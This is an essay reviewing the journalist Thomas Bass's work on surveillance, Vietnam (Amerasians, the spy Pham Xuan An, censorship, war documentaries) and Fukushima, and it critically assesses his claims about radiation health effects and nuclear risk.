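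A year earlier, in *Open Systems*, Bass (2011) defended open standards, public rules that let anyone build on a computer system without paying royalties. He contrasted them with the "walled gardens" of companies that want to keep their users inside. These companies track people to make money, and he argued that this matters politically because police states like the same tools. He called for pushing back and keeping the web open.

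In 2016, Bass answered a question on Edge about recent scientific news with "Seeing Our Cyborg Selves", a piece about lenses. He pointed out that plastic lenses now cost pennies and that software was getting better at analysing what they recorded, so cameras could go everywhere. He blamed this for both selfies and surveillance, but he was not hostile to machine vision itself, which he expected to make self-driving cars cheaper to insure than ordinary ones.

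In his most theoretical answer, *Information Pathology*, Bass (2017) blamed part of the modern confusion about facts on a gap in information theory. The theory was the work of Claude Shannon, who had also helped to build the first roulette computer. Shannon measured information by surprise. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a message that was certain in advance carries none. Bass's example is the comedian George Carlin's weatherman, who forecasts that tonight will be dark. By Shannon's measure the forecast contains no information, yet the audience laughs because it hears a joke about pompous experts and unreliable predictions.

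Shannon had said that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, so leaving it out is a limit of his theory and not a mistake in it. Bass goes too far when he says that information theory "has not budged" since 1948. Mathematicians have extended it a great deal, and philosophers began trying to add meaning to it in the 1950s. A better theory also probably would not do much about propaganda, which works on people who understand the message.

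He had long worried about the loss of meaning. In *The questions that have disappeared are eschatological*, Bass (2001) described waiting for the new millennium in the Place de la Concorde in Paris, where the guillotine once stood. The crowd stood before an Egyptian obelisk that nobody could read and counted down to fireworks that never came. He thought consumer society had stopped asking about ultimate ends, but he expected the questions to return. In 2018, contributors to Brockman's last round supplied only a question, and Bass asked what libraries we will need when cloning "becomes infinitely expandable".

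### "Our Post-Privacy World"

Bass brought these themes together in 2020 in *Our Post-Privacy World*, a long cover story for The American Scholar. He starts with the panopticon, which Samuel Bentham devised in Russia in the 1780s and his brother Jeremy, the philosopher, tried to sell to the British government as a prison. The inmates cannot see into the central tower where an overseer sits, so they never know when he is watching and end up policing themselves.

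Bass then describes how the technology moved from government to business. After the September 2001 attacks, Rear Admiral John Poindexter set up Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to collect huge amounts of data. He also planned a market where people could bet on future terrorist attacks, and had to resign over it in 2003. Bass argues that Google and Facebook then turned the same approach into a business and made better use of it than the spies had.

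He is less clear about whether surveillance works. He calls indiscriminate collection "dubious" because it cannot separate signal from noise, and says that most of the 50,000 reports American intelligence analysts write each year go unread. During the Vietnam War, the United States hung sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to detect human sweat and urine, and the North Vietnamese defeated them by putting buckets of urine in the trees. But he quotes the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who thinks that with only 300 "likes" Facebook can predict a person's behaviour better than their spouse can.

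Both can be true, because spies and advertisers have different problems. If an agency screens 300 million people for 300 terrorists with a test that is right 99% of the time, it will flag 297 of the terrorists and about three million innocent people. An advertiser can tolerate mistakes like that because, as with the roulette players, it only has to be right slightly more often than chance.

Some of the numbers in the article are less impressive than they look. Bass asked Google for everything it held on him and received 214 gigabytes, which he equates to a book of nearly 14 million pages. The archive included his photographs and correspondence, so much of it was probably material he had chosen to store. He writes that China had more than 350 million cameras in 2020 and projects one for every four citizens by 2021, but the projection in a caption, more than 560 million by then, would be closer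 to one for every two and a half.

In the University at Albany's *Thomas Bass Draws an Unsettling Portrait of a Post-Privacy World*, Bass offered no solution this time, saying that a journalist who can describe a situation cannot necessarily predict the way out of it. San Francisco had banned facial recognition in 2019, but he thought the ban might be only symbolic, since most people happily use the same technology to sort their photos and unlock their computers. He called surveillance an arms race in which the people being watched keep learning new disguises. He said that avoiding the casinos' cameras had been "a big part" of the roulette project, and that his team had invented several disguises.

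He wrote the article during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were accepting medical tracking for safety, and he ends by warning that they may regret it. In his CV he lists one more piece on the subject as forthcoming, "Surveillance is the New Social", an introduction to a book called *Job Security*. The introduction's title shortens a line from the 2020 article about people learning to embrace surveillance as a form of social media.

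## Reporting on Vietnam, censorship and Fukushima, 1991 to 2026

Bass has written three books about Vietnam, more than on any other subject. He reached draft age during the war. He told Bump (2025), in *UAlbany English Professor Featured in Netflix’s New Vietnam War Documentary*, that he spent years resisting conscription and finally got lucky in the draft lottery. The first article about Vietnam listed in his CV, from 1991, is about a refugee returning home.

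### Vietnamerica

*Vietnamerica* (1996) began as a book about refugees in general. Bass was living outside Utica, in upstate New York, and drove downtown to look for the refugee centre. He told Kalb (2013), in *Q&A with Professor Thomas Bass*, that he asked a tall red-haired boy for directions, but the boy spoke no English. The boy was an Amerasian, the child of an American father and a Vietnamese mother, and Utica was a major resettlement site for Amerasians.

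The Amerasian Homecoming Act, which Congress passed in 1987, let Amerasian children move to the United States with close relatives and receive refugee benefits. Parker (2005), in *UAlbany in the News*, puts the airlift at 100,000 people, including family members. Few Amerasians could prove who their fathers were, so an American-looking face was often enough to get a visa. Because the visa also covered relatives, people who wanted to leave Vietnam bought the children and posed as their families. Bass found that after arriving in America, such a family might put the child out on the street and keep the benefits.

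Bass's website quotes the writer Tobias Wolff calling *Vietnamerica* "a troubling, unflinching, profoundly humane achievement". Vietnamese officials also seem to have liked the book. In 2005 the government invited Bass and other foreign correspondents to the thirtieth anniversary of the war's end, and several Vietnamese newspapers ran pieces on him, mostly because of the book.

He kept in touch with the Amerasians he had met. In 2013 he told Kalb that he testified in many court cases and received a couple of requests for help a month from fathers or children. American law required the deportation of refugees who committed certain crimes, but Vietnam would not take Amerasians back. Bass said they therefore stayed in prison for life unless lawyers intervened. This overstates the general rule, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the government normally cannot hold people indefinitely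 when no country will accept them. Those it releases still have deportation orders and can be detained again.

### The Spy Who Loved Us

Pham Xuan An was the first Vietnamese staff correspondent for a major American news outlet, according to WNYC Studios' *The Spy Who Loved Us*. He worked for *Time* in Saigon from 1965 to 1976 and ran the bureau alone after the city fell. He also spied for North Vietnam. He wrote reports in invisible ink or hid them in spring rolls, and couriers took them to the Viet Cong's tunnels at Cu Chi, outside Saigon, and then on to Hanoi. The journalist Stanley Karnow revealed his spying in 1990.

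Bass published a profile of An in *The New Yorker* in 2005 and expanded it into a book, *The Spy Who Loved Us*, in 2009. He says he interviewed An for 14 years. A listing by the bookseller World of Books dates their first conversations to 1992, and An died in 2006, so the 14 years cover their whole acquaintance, including a final period when An was trying to stop the book.

The most important finding was that An had done more than analyse American strategy. He had 16 military medals, most of them for direct involvement in military campaigns, according to IRE (2009), an association of investigative reporters. An had hidden their number from Bass and other Americans. Bass told Kalb that An was "all over" the defeat of the South Vietnamese army's invasion of Laos in 1971 and that "he wiped them out".

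It is hard to establish whether An's intelligence changed the outcome of battles. The medals show that Hanoi valued his work, but they cannot show that a battle would have gone differently without him. The invasion of Laos had other problems, including a congressional ban on American ground troops there. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Spy Who Loved Us* is more careful, saying that his intelligence "purportedly" helped decide several battles. Bass says that historians will not get answers about the war until Vietnam opens its archives, which he does not expect soon.

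After the magazine article, An told Bass that he no longer had permission to talk to him. According to HistoryNet's *The Spy Who Loved Us*, the authorities would accept an article but did not want Bass to write a book. Bass thinks An became nervous because the questions were getting too close to the truth, and that An was still reporting to his old headquarters. But in 2005 the political scientist Larry Berman, a rival whose biography *Perfect Spy* came out in 2007, was also visiting An at home. An or his superiors may simply have preferred Berman's book.

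Loren Jenkins, who had covered the war from Saigon, was less impressed than most, partly because of Berman's biography. In his Washington Monthly review, *The quiet vietnamese*, he wrote that much of Bass's story of An's life "is not new". This is fair for the outline, which Karnow and Berman had already told. Bass's main addition was to treat An as a soldier as well as an observer, which is also the part outsiders can least easily check.

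The title comes from An, who told Bass that he loved the United States while working to defeat it. Bass believed this claim was part of An's cover but also partly true. One piece of evidence is An's response when North Vietnamese soldiers captured Robert Sam Anson, a *Time* reporter. Bass told WNYC Studios that An took a great risk by sending word that they should not kill Anson.

### Censorship in Vietnam

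Bass used the Vietnamese translation of *The Spy Who Loved Us* to study censorship. In the preface to *Censorship in Vietnam: Brave New World* (2017), he describes his plan to "wire the book like a literary seismometer". He added terms to the publishing contract requiring the publisher to tell him about every change, then spent five years arguing over them. Nha Nam, a Hanoi publisher, brought out the censored translation in 2014. The same year, pro&contra, a Berlin website run by the exiled novelist Pham Thi Hoai, published an uncut version.

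Most of the cutting happened before any official saw the text, and Bass considers self-censorship the biggest problem. As he explains in the University at Albany's *The Missing Words* (2017), editors first choose a translator who knows what to avoid, and then remove anything sensitive themselves. The book then goes to censors in publishing and cultural bureaus around the country. By the end, chapters, jokes and people in the story had been removed, and euphemisms had replaced plain words.

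His method could record a change but not always the reason for it. Bass and his editors disagreed over the name of an area outside Saigon, which he wanted to call the Forest of Assassins and they wanted to call Seacoast Shrubs. They also disagreed over An's folksy southern speech, which the editors tried to standardise. This may have been political, since the south had lost the war, but a publisher might also expect young northern readers to find the dialect difficult. Bass does not speak fluent Vietnamese, so he relied on others to judge the wording. The authorities also allowed him to promote the censored edition in person on a three-week tour of Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City in 2014, and *Tuoi Tre*, a Communist youth newspaper, interviewed him.

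The second half of the book is about Vietnamese writers. Bao Ninh, who wrote the war novel *The Sorrow of War*, told Bass that he writes all night and destroys the pages in the morning. The American novelist Tim O'Brien praised the portraits of these writers, and even severe critics found them moving.

Scholars of Vietnam objected to the rest. The historian Peter Zinoman called the book's errors "annoying", and a later academic reviewer thought they damaged Bass's credibility as a narrator. The serious ones include Bass's claim that hardliners removed Prime Minister Nguyen Tan Dung in a coup. Dung served two full terms and then failed to win the party leadership in 2016. Bass also treats *Doi Moi*, Vietnam's market reforms, as a cultural opening, and writes that all Vietnamese students in the United States are party members or children of the elite, although there were about 29,000 of them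 and many held scholarships.

The book's worst mistake is to present Duong Trung Quoc, whom Bass calls "my censor", as the one government censor he met. Quoc was a member of parliament who did not belong to the Communist Party, often criticised the government and had himself been censored. Bass therefore has no interview with an official censor, and the book is in effect a study of frightened editors.

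Bass was also much less sceptical of dissidents than of publishers. He repeats, without asking for evidence, Pham Thi Hoai's claim that every Vietnamese official must train in China once a year. He asked Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel living in exile, to confirm facts about An, and Bui Tin's praise for the book now appears on Bass's website. Bass's CV lists no reply to the academic reviews. His general point about self-censorship does not depend on these details, but readers interested in how the Vietnamese state works would need to check them elsewhere.

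### Two television histories of the war

In 2017 the American public broadcaster PBS showed *The Vietnam War*, a ten-part series by Ken Burns and Lynn Novick. Bass reviewed it for the *Mekong Review* in *America's amnesia*. He wrote that everything wrong with the series is apparent in the first five minutes, when a narrator describes a war "begun in good faith". He thought the film-makers wanted "healing" more than truth, but he liked their archive footage and their Vietnamese interviewees, including Bao Ninh.

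Bass has since overstated this complaint. In 2025 he told Bump that Burns had described a noble cause begun by honourable men. The series' narrator says that decent people began the war in good faith, but in the same sentence blames "fateful misunderstandings, American overconfidence, and Cold War miscalculation". Still, "good faith" is arguably too kind to presidents who lied about the war.

In May 2024 a producer asked Bass to appear in *Turning Point: The Vietnam War*, a five-part series by Brian Knappenberger that Netflix released on 30 April 2025, fifty years after the fall of Saigon. Bass agreed, and asked in return to interview Knappenberger and watch him work. The result was *Netflix Goes to Vietnam*, an essay in *The American Scholar* that Bass dates to December 2025.

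Bass arrived for the first day of filming with 60 pages of notes, mostly about the war's origins. In the finished series he has a small part, which he compares to a Greek chorus. Knappenberger cut the subject Bass cared about most, the CIA officer Edward Lansdale, who helped build the South Vietnamese state in the 1950s. Bass argues that if the United States had not created South Vietnam, there would have been no war to defend it. In a 1955 battle in Saigon, Lansdale's allies fought mainly against the Binh Xuyen, a criminal militia with French sympathisers. Bass describes the battle as a fight between Lansdale's side and French colonial forces, which understates the importance of the local struggle for power.

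Despite the cuts, Bass told Bump that the series was "more honest and more revelatory" than Burns's. He particularly admired the White House tapes and the decision to open with Scott Camil, a Marine who confessed to war crimes and joined the antiwar movement.

Mark Moyar, in *Netflix Blunders into Vietnam*, objects to that same opening. Moyar is a military historian at Hillsdale College and a leading "revisionist", a historian who argues that the war made strategic sense and that the United States could have won it. He sees little difference between the two series and thinks both take the antiwar side. He points out that Vietnam Veterans Against the War never included more than 1% of veterans, and that 90% of combat veterans in a postwar survey said they were glad to have served. He also notes that Knappenberger does not mention Camil's proposal to assassinate congressmen who supported the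 war.

A veteran can be glad to have served and still think the war was a mistake, so these figures do not fully support Moyar's point. His complaints about omissions are stronger. The series describes no battle involving American troops between their arrival in 1965 and the Tet Offensive of 1968. It spends nearly twenty minutes on the American massacre at My Lai and less than three on the Communist one at Hue, where by Moyar's count at least 3,000 civilians died. It also barely covers Congress's cuts to South Vietnam's military aid in 1974. However, Moyar is wrong to call My Lai the only large atrocity by American troops. In 1967 an army platoon called Tiger Force killed unarmed villagers for months, and reporters at the *Toledo Blade* later put the number of victims in the hundreds.

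Moyar and Bass also disagree about An. Moyar says An was one of the Communist agents who fed American reporters misinformation in 1963 that helped turn the United States against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. If this is right, An's journalism was part of his spying, and he deserved less trust than his American colleagues placed in him.

### Return to Fukushima

Bass also came to his latest subject, Fukushima, by accident. He was on holiday in Japan in 2018 when a former student, now a journalist, offered to take him there. He saw thousands of workers scraping contaminated soil off the fields, he told Bump (2025) in *UAlbany Professor’s Book Chronicles Life in Fukushima’s Nuclear Aftermath*. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami had killed nearly 20,000 people and cut the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, where three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people had to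 leave their homes.

He wrote several articles about the disaster from 2020 onwards, went back in 2022, and turned the material into a book, *Return to Fukushima* (2025). OR Books published it that year, according to a library catalogue and his current CV, and the first reviews appeared in the same year. An older CV (Bass, 2023) lists the publisher as Bui Jones of Oxford and the year as 2023, while the University at Albany's faculty page lists OR Books, 2024. Both entries probably record plans that changed.

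Bass argues that the disaster is still going on. The melted fuel is so radioactive that it destroys the robots sent to find it. The plant's owner, Tepco, hopes to finish dismantling the reactors by 2051. But in Bass's 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reprinted in *Mother Jones* that year, a local physicist tells him that Tepco has so far removed a piece the size of a grain of rice from the 880 tons of melted fuel. Officials may call a town decontaminated after clearing as little as 15% of its radioactive soil. They also raised the permitted dose there from 1 millisievert a year to 20, which had been a limit for nuclear workers.

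The best parts of this reporting are about people who have learned to live with the contamination, whom Bass calls "Argonauts of the Anthropocene". A group of mothers runs a laboratory that tests food, soil and seawater, because they found official information late or incomplete. An innkeeper has organised volunteers to map radioactive hot spots and has taken people to Chernobyl to see how residents there cope.

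He returned in January 2026, with support from the Pulitzer Center, and attended a coming-of-age ceremony in Okuma, the town nearest the reactors. Without the disaster, 135 young people would have been eligible. Ten came, and none of them lived in Okuma. But he also met a rice farmer who had just brought in a bumper harvest and doubled his land.

The book has had good reviews, mostly from people who already opposed nuclear power. The Jesuit magazine *America* (2026) called it "timely and important". Folkers (2025), who works for the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, praised its honesty in *Return to Fukushima*. Elaine Graham-Leigh, writing for the socialist website Counterfire, agreed with Bass about reactors but thought he was too ready to blame ordinary people for wanting cheap energy. She pointed out that governments built the industry because they wanted nuclear weapons.

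### The evidence on radiation

Bass's claims about health are much weaker than his reporting on the clean-up. In the 2026 article he writes that thyroid cancer used to affect one child in a million in Fukushima and that doctors have now found 400 cases among 380,000 people, a rate "1,000 times higher". His arithmetic is correct, since 400 in 380,000 is about 1,050 in a million, but the two figures aren't comparable. The first is roughly the number of children who fall ill and are diagnosed in one year. The second includes every cancer that doctors found in five rounds of ultrasound scans, mostly in young people without symptoms, who also grew older between rounds. Such screening finds many small tumours that might never have caused trouble.

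The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, concluded that screening explains the increase. Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives two of the committee's reasons. Children who were under five at the time of the accident had no excess of thyroid cancer, whereas at Chernobyl that age group had a large one. The Fukushima cancers also appeared within one to three years, too soon compared with Chernobyl, where they began after four or five. Murphy reports a third reason in *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*, which is that doctors using similar equipment in three unaffected prefectures found thyroid cysts and nodules just as often. Bass mentions overdiagnosis only as the government's defence against a lawsuit by patients, so his readers would not know that the UN's experts support this explanation.

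The UN Information Service (2021) reported the committee's view that future effects such as cancer are "unlikely to be discernible", meaning too few to detect against the normal rate. The committee did not show that the radiation was harmless, and its own estimates allow for about 16 to 50 radiation-caused thyroid cancers among girls exposed before birth or up to age five. Bass is right to distrust officials who say there is no risk, but a few dozen cases are very different from a thousandfold increase.

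His most vivid example also needs some arithmetic. In 2022 a resident gave him a wild mushroom that contained 88,000 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, nearly 900 times Japan's legal limit for food. An adult who eats caesium-137 receives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts per becquerel, so a whole kilogram of these mushrooms would give

88,000 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0011 sieverts,

or 1.1 millisieverts. That is about the normal public limit for a year. One meal would do little harm, but a family that lived on foraged food, as some in these hills used to, could receive a worrying dose.

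Bass is similarly one-sided about the treated cooling water Tepco has released into the Pacific since 2023. He notes that Tepco's planned tritium release, 22 trillion becquerels a year, is less than 1% of what Canada's reactors discharge. He is more worried about other radioactive elements in the storage tanks, and Tepco's record of false safety data gives him good reason to be suspicious. But the company treats the water again before releasing it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency judged in 2023 that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible.

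The evacuation did more measurable harm than the radiation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the stress and disruption that followed the disaster. Many of the dead were old people who had been moved out of hospitals and care homes. Defenders of nuclear power use this to argue that fear is more dangerous than radiation. The deaths also support Bass's argument, because the accident forced 160,000 people to leave home and wind farms never cause evacuations of that size.

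Bass goes further and calls nuclear accidents "predictable and inevitable". Official investigators blamed the Fukushima disaster on Tepco and its regulators, and concluded that waterproof doors and better emergency power could have prevented it. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, shut down safely. Bass answers that in every country with reactors, companies cut corners and regulators let them. His worry about these institutions is reasonable, but some of them are better than others.

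Any judgement of the risk also depends on the alternative. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Bass wants renewables rather than coal, and solar power is about as safe as nuclear. He cites Doyne Farmer, the physicist who once led the roulette project. Farmer thinks that batteries and green hydrogen can cover windless nights, and he dismisses people who call this impossible as idiots.
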